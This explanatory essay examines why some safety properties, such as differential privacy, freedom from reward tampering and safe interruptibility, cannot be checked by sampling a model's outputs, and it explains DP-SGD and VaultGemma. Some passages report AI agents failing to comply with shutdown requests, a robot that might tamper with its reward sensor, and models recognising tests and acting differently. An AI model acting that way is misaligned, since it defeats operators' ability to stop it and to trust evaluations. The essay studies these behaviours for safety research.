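# Safety properties of training processes and incentives that behavioural testing cannot reveal

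## Training algorithms, trained models and behavioural tests

Developers usually judge the safety of an AI system by running it and deciding whether its outputs are acceptable. Some safety properties instead concern how developers trained the system, or what it would have done in circumstances that never came up. Examples include a guarantee that a model reveals almost nothing about any one person in its training data, and a guarantee that a learning agent has nothing to gain by interfering with its reward signal.

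In a thought experiment, two machines hold the ages of the same ten people, and both print 42 whenever someone presses a button. The first is built to print 42 whatever the ages are. The second prints the average age, which happens to be 42. An onlooker who knows how the second machine works, and already knows nine of the ages, which add up to 380, can work out from its output that the tenth person is 40 (10 × 42 − 380). The onlooker learns nothing from the first machine. Only the first machine protects the people in the data, even though the outputs are identical. If a 90-year-old replaced the 40-year-old, the second machine would print 47, while the first would still print 42.

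*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (Cohen, Altman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version of the first machine, a "Zero mechanism" that outputs 0 whatever its input. The paper argues that privacy law should not restrict publishing this output, since it bears no relation to the data, provided the builder chose the constant without consulting anyone's record. A machine that always prints "Alice is tall" reveals nothing about Alice if its builder made the sentence up, but it may well reveal something if the builder looked at her data first. So even a machine that ignores its input can leak information, and the only way to find out whether it does is to examine how it was made. The paper applies the same reasoning to models such as GPT-4, which developers build from data, and argues that one should examine the learning process that produced the model.

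### The algorithm, the model and the outputs

Everyday talk about "the AI" does not distinguish between the training algorithm, the trained model and the model's outputs. The training algorithm is the procedure, usually a random one, that turns data into a trained model. The trained model is, in most current systems, a very large set of numbers called weights. The outputs are what the model produces on particular inputs. People design the training algorithm directly and get the trained model by running it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

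Chance sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so training again on identical data may produce a different model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a training run as a single draw from a range of possible models. A trained language model also typically picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers.

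Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much training runs with the same set-up differ, using models that detect whether an answer to a question is made up. They ran each of 36 recipes (a base model, data, procedure and settings) 59 times, with each run producing one model, or checkpoint. With one recipe, which trained the language model RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five missed the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. Almost no run scored near the average. Part of the spread comes from the data, because the random seed also determined which examples each run drew from a larger pool. However, Choi and colleagues cite earlier work that found failed runs even when the training set was held fixed.

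If one training run in five fails, that failure rate is a property of the training algorithm and its data. Each checkpoint either works or does not, so a person who downloads a single good checkpoint has no record of the rate.

Some training is more consistent than this. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing family of small language models, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, with some outlier runs. The distinction between algorithm and model does not depend on how much results vary between runs. For example, the averaging machine is deterministic, but its privacy problem still lies in the procedure.

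Under older definitions of anonymity, an inspector could check whether a published dataset complied by looking at it. According to the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, one of the core insights behind differential privacy was to treat anonymity as a property of the process that produces the dataset, not of the dataset itself.

### What a tester can reach

From here on, a behavioural test means running a finished system on chosen inputs a finite number of times and judging the outputs. One example is asking a chatbot a thousand questions about poisons and counting how often it helps. Another is running a robot's controller through fifty simulated streets.

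*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for a whole programme of observing AI agents, altering their surroundings and working out their strategies. It opens with two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A tester who records only the discount will rate them equally. But the conversation is also output, and a tester who reads it can tell the negotiators apart, whereas the two machines that print 42 produce no further output to examine.

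What a tester can learn depends on their access, and four kinds of access matter here. A tester with query access can choose inputs and see one model's outputs. With access to the weights, the tester can also inspect the model's internal activity and train it further. A tester who can run the training algorithm repeatedly can change the data, retrain and compare the resulting models. A tester with the algorithm's source code can reason about what the algorithm would do on datasets that nobody has tried.

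Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it with permission to inspect every component. In the same analogy, rerunning the training algorithm is like ordering more cars from the factory, and reading the source code is like studying the factory's plans. They argue that an auditor needs at least query access, because only the trained model shows how the deployed system behaves, and the same data or training procedure can produce many different models. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that the trained model alone gives no insight into the developers' process.

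The third kind of access has a precise definition in privacy research. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018), a tester picks a database, feeds it to an algorithm whose owner claims it is private, receives a random answer, and repeats. Depending on the version, the tester either knows nothing else about the algorithm or has a complete description of it from the owner, whom the tester does not have to trust.

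"Black-box" access reliably means queries only, but auditors use "white-box" to mean different things. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it to mean access to the weights and internal activity plus the ability to retrain, and puts source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". Cen and Alur include the source code and training procedure but typically not the data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data as well. So an auditor who reports white-box access may not have seen how the developers made the model.

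External evaluators often get the least access and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict them to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Two evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

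### Chance, policy and reward

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives the example of a survey that asks people whether they are following social-distancing rules. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say Yes for heads or No for tails. Someone who follows the rules therefore says Yes with probability 75% and No with probability 25%, and for someone who breaks them these probabilities are reversed.

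Those two distributions, one for each true answer, describe the survey procedure completely. Gilbert and McMillan think of a randomised algorithm the same way, as a collection of output distributions, one for every possible database. The 75 and the 25 are properties of the procedure, not of a single output such as a "No" on a form.

An expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. If 300 of 1,000 respondents follow the rules and 700 do not, the expected number of Yes answers is 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400. A particular survey might return 390 or 415. A guarantee about an expected value therefore allows individual results that are much worse than the average.

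The remaining terms describe agents, which are systems that act. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. For a cleaning robot whose battery is either full or low, one policy is to clean when it is full and recharge when it is low. A random policy might clean when the battery is full and toss a coin between cleaning and recharging when it is low. Reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Suppose the designers set the reward at 1 for a cleaned room, −20 for running flat in the corridor and 0 for recharging. If cleaning on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten and the robot otherwise runs flat, the expected immediate reward for cleaning is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 for recharging.

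A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such a situation. It lists the states (full, low, flat), the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning is a family of training algorithms that look for a good policy in such a process through experience. The robot is not given the nine-in-ten figure. It tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that have led to more reward. It tries to maximise the expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, so a trip to the charger can be worthwhile because of the rooms the robot cleans afterwards.

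The designers want clean rooms, but the robot receives a number from a sensor or program, and that number may not match how clean the rooms are.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Learning that something is true has different consequences from making it true. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) illustrates this with a database that records whether people, including Ada and her son Byron, have a certain genetic condition. Anyone who learns that Ada has the condition should think Byron is more likely to have it too, and should raise their estimate of the database's total count by more than one. If a clerk instead changes Ada's entry from "no" to "yes", the count rises by exactly one and Byron's entry stays the same. The clerk's edit is a causal intervention, which sets a variable directly, overriding its usual causes, and changes only that variable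 and its effects.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a system that chooses which posts to show a user. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both influence how often the user clicks. Suppose one user saw political posts and clicked four times. How often would she have clicked if the posts had been apolitical? Answering this means holding fixed everything about her that the posts did not affect, such as her mood that morning, swapping the posts, and working out her new opinions and clicks. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user on the same occasion, so the answer has to come from a causal model, or from an experiment on other users who are assumed to be similar.

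*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) studies how a model's predictions would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data. It distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave on average, across the randomness of training, from how this particular model would have turned out. The second question has a definite answer only if the starting weights and the order of the data stay fixed, so that only the dataset varies.

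### Which properties, and who relies on them

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. It matters to anyone whose medical file or messages end up in a training set. cleverhans' *To guarantee privacy, focus on the algorithms, not the data* (2021) points out that statistics and trained models can be unsafe to release even though they summarise many people, and gives the example of attackers who reconstruct records from published tables of counts. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) stresses that differential privacy is a property that many different techniques can have, rather than a particular technique for scrambling data.

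Machine unlearning addresses requests to delete a file after a model has been trained on it. Erasing the file from a server does not change the model. The person making the request wants a model that the file has not influenced, and whether a model meets that requirement depends on its history.

Designers can seldom write down everything they care about, so an agent that takes the highest-scoring action may exploit something they left out. A quantilizer instead chooses at random from the higher-scoring part of a range of actions that people already trust to be safe on average. This puts an upper limit on the expected harm, including kinds of harm the designers never thought to measure.

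The cleaning robot's reward comes from a sensor. If covering the sensor would bring more reward than cleaning, a good enough learner might discover this. Before the robot takes any action, anyone deploying it can check whether its set-up rewards such tampering by drawing a causal influence diagram, which maps what an agent decides, what it observes and what it is rewarded for.

Safe interruptibility matters to operators who may need to stop an AI agent. An agent that people repeatedly interrupt while it learns may come to avoid the places where interruptions happen. A safely interruptible agent instead ends up acting as if no one would ever interrupt it again. The report *Singapore Consensus 2026* names interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. An operator can press the off switch to test whether an agent stops, but this doesn't show what the agent has learned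 from being stopped, which depends on its learning rule.

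## Why some properties cannot be read off a sample of outputs

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem when they tried to define secrecy, and they developed a precise vocabulary for it. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) model a system as the set of all traces it could produce. A trace is the full sequence of states that the system passes through in one execution, such as one chatbot conversation or one day of a cleaning robot's work.

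A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if every trace it could produce is in that set. One example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Anyone with the log of a single execution can check whether that execution broke the rule.

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing a system that a policy allows. It applies to all of a system's possible executions together. For example, "The mean response time over all executions is less than one second" is a hyperproperty. A system can satisfy it even if one execution is full of ten-second waits, as long as the other executions are fast enough. Requiring a mean response time below one second in each execution would instead be a trace property.

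### Noninterference

The standard example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, for every trace of the system there must be a trace in which the high-clearance users enter nothing and the low-clearance users see the same things.

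Suppose a shared printer shows a clerk an estimated wait of five minutes on a morning when a general has also sent documents. The display reveals that someone else is printing if the clerk would have seen two minutes without the general's documents, but not if the clerk would still have seen five. The log for that morning records "five minutes" in both cases. The two machines that print 42 differ in the same way, with the ages in the role of the general's documents.

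Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system that always outputs the secret bit violates this policy and leaks the secret every time. Yet each of its runs is also a possible run of the first system, so no single run shows the violation. This cannot happen with a trace property, because a system that satisfies one still satisfies it after some of its possible behaviours are removed.

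### What an output can confirm or refute

"This chatbot never gives instructions for making nerve gas" is a trace property. One transcript containing such instructions refutes it. A thousand clean transcripts do not prove it, but each could have revealed a violation. By contrast, a single output from the printer neither confirms nor refutes noninterference.

Two outputs may be enough to refute the property. If the printer is deterministic, and the clerk does the same things on two mornings but waits for different lengths of time depending on what the general did, the printer fails. Some hyperproperties take more runs to refute. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that stores a secret in k pieces and must never give out all of them, even over separate executions. Detecting a violation may take k runs.

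Other hyperproperties cannot even be refuted by observing executions. In *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) first consider a policy under which all executions must agree about when some event occurs. An observer can never confirm that this policy holds, because there may be unseen executions, but two executions that disagree refute it. Under a second policy, every execution must have some other execution that agrees with it. An observer can neither confirm nor refute this one, since a missing partner might appear on the next run. Stucki and colleagues prove that a large class of "for every run there exists another" policies cannot be refuted for this reason. A limit on the average response time over all executions cannot be refuted either, because enough fast unobserved runs could bring the average down, however slow the observed ones were.

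Differential privacy adds probabilities. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, devised a logic for hyperproperties of random systems and expressed differential privacy in it. A random algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

The two sides of the inequality describe the same algorithm run on different databases, so the inequality relates whole collections of runs. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour apply it to the coin-flip survey. A person gives a particular answer with probability 75% if it is true for them and 25% if it is false. The ratio is three, so the survey is private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A survey where everyone answers honestly without flipping coins produces forms marked "Yes" that look the same, but its ratio is infinite and it gives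 no privacy.

When a property involves probabilities, even a pair of forms cannot refute it, because the inequality concerns how often each answer would appear. Clarkson and Schneider fit such properties into their framework by recording the probability of each step in the trace, but a tester who sees only outputs does not see these probabilities.

### Four reasons a sample can fall short

Differential privacy concerns how a training run compares with another run on slightly different data. If a hospital trains a model on 50,000 patient files, including Ada's, the property relates that run to one on the same files with hers changed or removed. Nobody carried out the second run, so however many questions a tester puts to the hospital's model, the answers all come from one side of the comparison.

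A quantilizer's guarantee limits expected cost, but most of that cost can come from events too rare to appear in testing. If one action in a million does $10 million of damage, that adds $10 to the expected cost of each action. A test of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of recording none of this damage.

Reward tampering raises questions about interventions that a test did not make. For example, the logs of a cleaning robot that has never touched its sensor do not show whether covering the sensor would increase its reward. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) express a question of this kind as a hyperproperty in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*. They ask whether a car makes an accident more likely by moving into the opposite lane when another car is approaching. Their formula compares two driving policies that may differ only when the second one makes that move.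 Records of a car that always stays in its lane cover only one of these policies.

Testers can sometimes make the intervention themselves. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and observed whether seven models stopped, in a total of 63,000 tests. The results show how the models responded to the interventions made, which were six wordings of the request in a set-up where agents could check that a request was genuine. Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every such request in a set of command-line tasks, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it had no means of checking the same requests.

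Finally, a property may concern the system's history. The machine that prints "Alice is tall" gives the same output whether or not its builder looked at her file. Claims that a developer has made a model unlearn someone's data are hard to check for the same reason. Safe interruptibility involves both history and interventions that were never made. It describes what an agent would come to do under many possible patterns of interruption, but any particular agent has undergone only one.

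### The rule of three

For rare events it is possible to calculate exactly how much a clean test is worth. Let p be the probability that a system fails on any one trial, and let the trials be independent. The probability of getting through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean record had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value satisfies

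(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or roughly one failure in 3,300 uses. A service that handles a million requests a day could therefore fail 300 times a day and still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

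The bound of 0.0003 holds only for the mix of situations that the tester sampled. If users or attackers send the system a different mix, it could fail more often than that.

To limit the expected cost of failures, we also need to know how much the worst failure could cost, not just how often failures happen. If the worst possible failure costs $1 million, 10,000 clean trials limit the expected cost to about $300 per use, but the same trials set no limit on expected cost if nobody can say how bad the worst failure would be.

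### Too few tests, and tests that models recognise

A tester may miss a fault simply by running too few tests, and more testing fixes that. Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of shutdown requests during bug-fixing tasks and 11.7% during command-line tasks. Anyone who had tried only the bug-fixing tasks would have badly underestimated the problem, but adding the second set of tasks revealed it.

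Some models can also tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in each, which makes the sample unrepresentative. A more realistic test would help with this problem, whereas the four reasons above apply even to a system that has no notion of a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues cite a best score of 0.83 on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues. Models do not always mention what they have noticed. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time,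 against 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought the subject up unprompted only 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. For the later Opus 4.7, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the model voiced such awareness in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and others in which this had at most small effects on its answers.

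### What more access makes possible

The main objection is that what testing can reveal depends on the tester's access. Clarkson and Schneider's own observer may reset the system and start a new execution at any time, and so can collect as many runs as time allows. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) shows that such an observer can test even some hyperproperties that involve probabilities. The method draws independent runs and tracks how well they fit each of two hypotheses, that a probability is slightly above a threshold or slightly below it. Sampling stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead to keep the chance of wrongly accepting either one within limits the tester set beforehand.

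In the coin-flip survey, an auditor might want to know whether people whose true answer is Yes say Yes more than 70% of the time. She accepts a 1% risk of error in each direction and a margin of five percentage points, so she compares 75% with 65%. She keeps a running score, adding ln(0.75/0.65), about 0.14, for each Yes and subtracting ln(0.35/0.25), about 0.34, for each No. She stops when the score rises above 4.6 or falls below −4.6. If the true figure is 75%, this takes about 200 answers on average. With a margin of half a point and a true figure of 70.5%, it would take about 19,000.

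Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs a margin, which they call an indifference region. Without it, the two hypotheses are identical and the test cannot separate them. Sampling can therefore support the claim that a secret barely changes the probabilities of a program's outputs, but not that it leaves them exactly the same. They tried the method on four security problems, including timing leaks in encryption, and in all but one case its accuracy matched the 1% error rates they had set.

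The objection is correct, and it narrows the claim to testers who have a finished system and cannot take the step that would help. That step is different for each of the four reasons. More samples reduce the problem of rare events, at the rate of 3/n. Comparing two worlds requires rerunning the training algorithm on altered data, so 200 samples means 200 training runs, and there are further limits on what such a test can establish about privacy. Untried interventions have to be carried out, which is easy with a sensor in a laboratory but much less attractive when it means giving a capable agent real control over its own reward. Establishing a model's history requires records, because retraining shows what a procedure tends to produce, not which procedure produced the model being tested.

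A tester with a full description of the system can sometimes avoid sampling. Stucki and colleagues get around their own impossibility result in some cases by letting the monitor analyse the program as well as watch it. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour give an algorithm that decides any formula in their logic for a finite system whose transition probabilities are known. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, extend this to noninterference in systems that take in new public and secret inputs at every step, with a procedure that runs in polynomial time. However, Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, prove that once the system also includes free choices of action, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Wang and colleagues note that exhaustive methods work only for small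 systems with the right structure. Training a large neural network involves far too large a system for these methods. Proofs of differential privacy for such training rely instead on the random noise that the algorithm adds at each step.

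## Differential privacy as a property of the training algorithm

A hospital that trains a model on patient files wants the model to learn about diseases without learning about individual patients. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain this distinction using a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may read the study and raise his premiums, but the study would have reached the same conclusion if he had refused to take part. Differential privacy limits how much his own record can change the results, so it does not protect him from the consequences of that conclusion.

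### The definition

The general definition adds a second parameter, δ, to the inequality for the coin-flip survey. A random algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. When M is a training algorithm, its output is a trained model, and S can be any collection of models, such as all those that complete "Ada's diagnosis is" with "diabetes". For this S, the probability of getting a model in S when Ada's file is in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The same inequality must hold with the two datasets swapped, and for every collection of models, every patient and every dataset the hospital might have had.

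With δ = 0, this is the stricter "pure" version that the survey satisfies. A positive δ allows rare failures. Gilbert and McMillan give the example of an algorithm that usually outputs 0 but, with probability δ, outputs a unique identifier for the whole database. This algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so δ has to be very small. Suppose a hospital with N patients picks one file at random and publishes it. Each patient's file has only a 1/N chance of being published, so the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it always exposes someone. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues therefore prefer a δ smaller than 1/N in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

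### Randomised response and max divergence

The coin-flip survey is an example of randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Each answer is true with probability 3/4, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. This ε is also a max divergence. The max divergence between two distributions P and Q is the largest log-ratio between the probabilities they give to the same event:

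D∞(P, Q) = max over events E of ln(P(E) / Q(E)).

The log-ratio between someone who follows the rules and someone who breaks them is ln 3 for Yes, −ln 3 for No and 0 for "Yes or No", so the max divergence is ln 3. Pure differential privacy requires the max divergence between M(D) and M(D′) to be at most ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′.

This also limits what anyone can learn from a form. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben breaks the rules, or odds of 1 to 9. Seeing Ben's "No" triples the odds to 3 to 9, so the manager should now think the chance is 25%. Neither answer can change the odds by more than a factor of three. Researchers can still estimate the fraction of the group who follow the rules. If a fraction A of all the answers are Yes, the estimate is 2A − 0.5.

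### A limit on expected harm

Dwork (2011) describes the goal of private data analysis as protecting participants from harm. The definition leads directly to a limit on expected harm. Suppose each possible output o would cost Ada some amount c(o), which is never negative. Let P(o) be the probability of that output with her record in the data, and Q(o) the probability without it. Pure differential privacy gives P(o) ≤ e^ε · Q(o) for every output. Multiplying both sides by c(o) and adding up over all outputs gives

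Σ P(o)·c(o) ≤ e^ε · Σ Q(o)·c(o).

So Ada's expected loss if she takes part is at most e^ε times her expected loss if she does not. If she would expect to lose $100 from the study without taking part, taking part raises this to at most about $111 when ε = 0.1, and to at most about $739 when ε = 2. The bound holds for every kind of loss that depends on the output, including losses nobody thought of when designing the algorithm.

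When δ is positive, the limit rises by δ times the largest possible cost. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a worst case of $10 million, this adds a tenth of a cent. If the cost has no ceiling, the (ε, δ) version does not limit its expected value.

### Post-processing and composition

Further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This property is called post-processing, and it follows from the definition. If someone applies a function f to a trained model, the event "f gives a result in S" is the same as the event "training gave one of the models that f maps into S", and the inequality already covers that event. The guarantee therefore extends to every answer that a privately trained model gives, whatever a user asks. It also holds when someone combines the output with other datasets. Dwork and Roth describe how attackers identified people in Netflix's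 "anonymised" film ratings by matching them with reviews on the Internet Movie Database. With a differentially private release, such matching works hardly any better against people in the data than against people outside it.

Querying the data again does weaken the privacy guarantee. If the survey asks Ben the same question twice, with fresh coin flips each time, he gives two true answers with probability 9/16 and two false ones with probability 1/16. The ratio of these probabilities is now nine, so ε has doubled to 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. In general, the ε values of separate analyses add up, which is called composition. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list composition alongside post-processing and group privacy. Under group privacy, a pure guarantee of ε for one record becomes a guarantee of kε for a group of k records.

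### How DP-SGD works

To make training private, Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence at every step. They chose this over adding noise to the finished weights because there is usually no useful limit on how far one record can move those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. For each example, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that example would change as each weight increased. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. DP-SGD replaces the average with

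(1/L) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC ],

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, L is the expected batch size, C is a limit on length and σ is the noise multiplier.

The program begins each step by sampling a batch, including each example independently with the same small probability q. If q is 1%, Ada's file is not used in 99% of steps, and the privacy loss from each step falls to roughly 1% of what it would be without sampling. If the program takes the files in a fixed order, an attacker who knows the order knows which steps used Ada's file, and this reduction is lost. Abadi and colleagues' proof assumes independent sampling, but in practice they shuffled the examples and cut them into batches, so the proof did not exactly match the program they ran.

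Next, the program clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to length C if it is longer. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, an unusual file could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise could be guaranteed to hide its influence. Clipping only the batch average would still let one example have a large influence. If 99 gradients have length 1 or less and one has length 10,000, the average points in almost the same direction as the outlier, and clipping the average doesn't change its direction. The outlier can therefore move the clipped average by up to 2. If the program clips each gradient separately, the outlier can move the average by only 0.01. Clipping distorts the average when C is small, but a larger C requires more noise.

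The program then adds the noise. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2006) set out the principle of matching noise to the largest change that one record can cause. After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the noise is proportional to C. Without noise, someone who saw an update and knew the other examples in the batch could subtract their gradients and be left with Ada's, much as the onlooker who knew nine ages worked out the tenth. Code that clips at 10 but adds noise meant for a limit of 1 adds only a tenth of the noise that the privacy proof requires. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that mistakes like this happen in practice.

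The weight update uses only the noisy average, so by the post-processing property it causes no further privacy loss. There is further loss if the developers consult the private data in some other way, for instance by training 20 versions with different settings and releasing the one that fits the patients best. Abadi and colleagues note that one can account for such a search by adding up the privacy losses of all the versions, though tighter methods exist.

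Finally, the program has to account for the total privacy loss over all the steps. The privacy loss of an output o is ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]), and max divergence is its largest possible value. Gaussian noise can, very rarely, produce outputs with an arbitrarily large loss, which is why DP-SGD needs a positive δ. For most outputs the loss is far below the worst case, so adding up worst cases greatly overstates the total. Abadi and colleagues' "moments accountant" instead tracks

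α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · privacy loss)]

for a range of values of λ. These quantities add up across steps, and at the end the accountant converts them into a guarantee with δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε). For a given amount of noise, ε then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best previous method gave ε = 9.34 after 100 passes through the data, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 400 passes the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. Both methods analyse the same training algorithm, and the moments accountant only gives a stronger guarantee for it. A developer who skips the accounting has no ε to report, although the model leaks no more as a result. A developer who counts too few steps reports an ε that is too low.

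Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training reached 98.3% accuracy, and private training reached 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data was the same 13-trillion-token dataset used for Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B.

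Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the number of useful gradients grows. Each batch still contained only about one in 25,000 of the training sequences, which helps explain why a noise multiplier of just 0.61 was enough. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says that the team began with simpler batches and switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise.

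An ε of 2 gives a much weaker guarantee than the values theorists often have in mind. Gilbert and McMillan suggest thinking of ε as about 0.1. Leaving aside the tiny δ, ε = 2 means that seeing the model can multiply the odds that a given sequence was in the training data by up to e², or about 7.4. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could become 88% sure. This is a worst-case limit, and a typical sequence may be much safer.

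### Hard cases

Suppose a hospital trains a model in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise, and the model happens to memorise nothing about its patients. The training algorithm is still not differentially private, because the definition also covers datasets the hospital did not have. A different patient with a very unusual file might have left a clear trace in the model. Ordinary training involves some randomness, but no proof shows that this is enough to hide a record.

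An algorithm that returns the same model whatever the data is perfectly private without any noise. But a deterministic algorithm that ever returns different models for different datasets cannot be private. If we turn one of those datasets into the other by changing one record at a time, at least one change must switch the model. The model returned just before that change has probability 1 with one dataset and 0 with its neighbour, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

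*VaultGemma* tests for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continues with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. The test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma and some in every non-private Gemma model, although the rate had been falling with newer models. If it fell to zero in a later non-private model, that model would pass the same test without any privacy guarantee. The test also looks only for exact or near-exact copies, so it would miss a model that revealed someone's diagnosis in different words. VaultGemma's guarantee comes from the proof, and the test checks that nothing has gone badly wrong. The guarantee still allows a privately trained model to state Ada's diagnosis correctly, perhaps by guessing, as long as it would have been nearly as likely to do so without her file.

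A fact that appears in many records gets much less protection. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but that it can generally provide information that occurs in many. Developers want this for the capital of France, but not for a home address posted on 30 websites. The *VaultGemma* report treats repeated sequences as separate records, and the training mixture could include one document up to seven times, although the limit was below three for most sources. For seven copies of a sequence, group privacy gives ε = 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million, and the permitted δ grows as well. The general bound therefore guarantees little, though the true leakage may be far lower.

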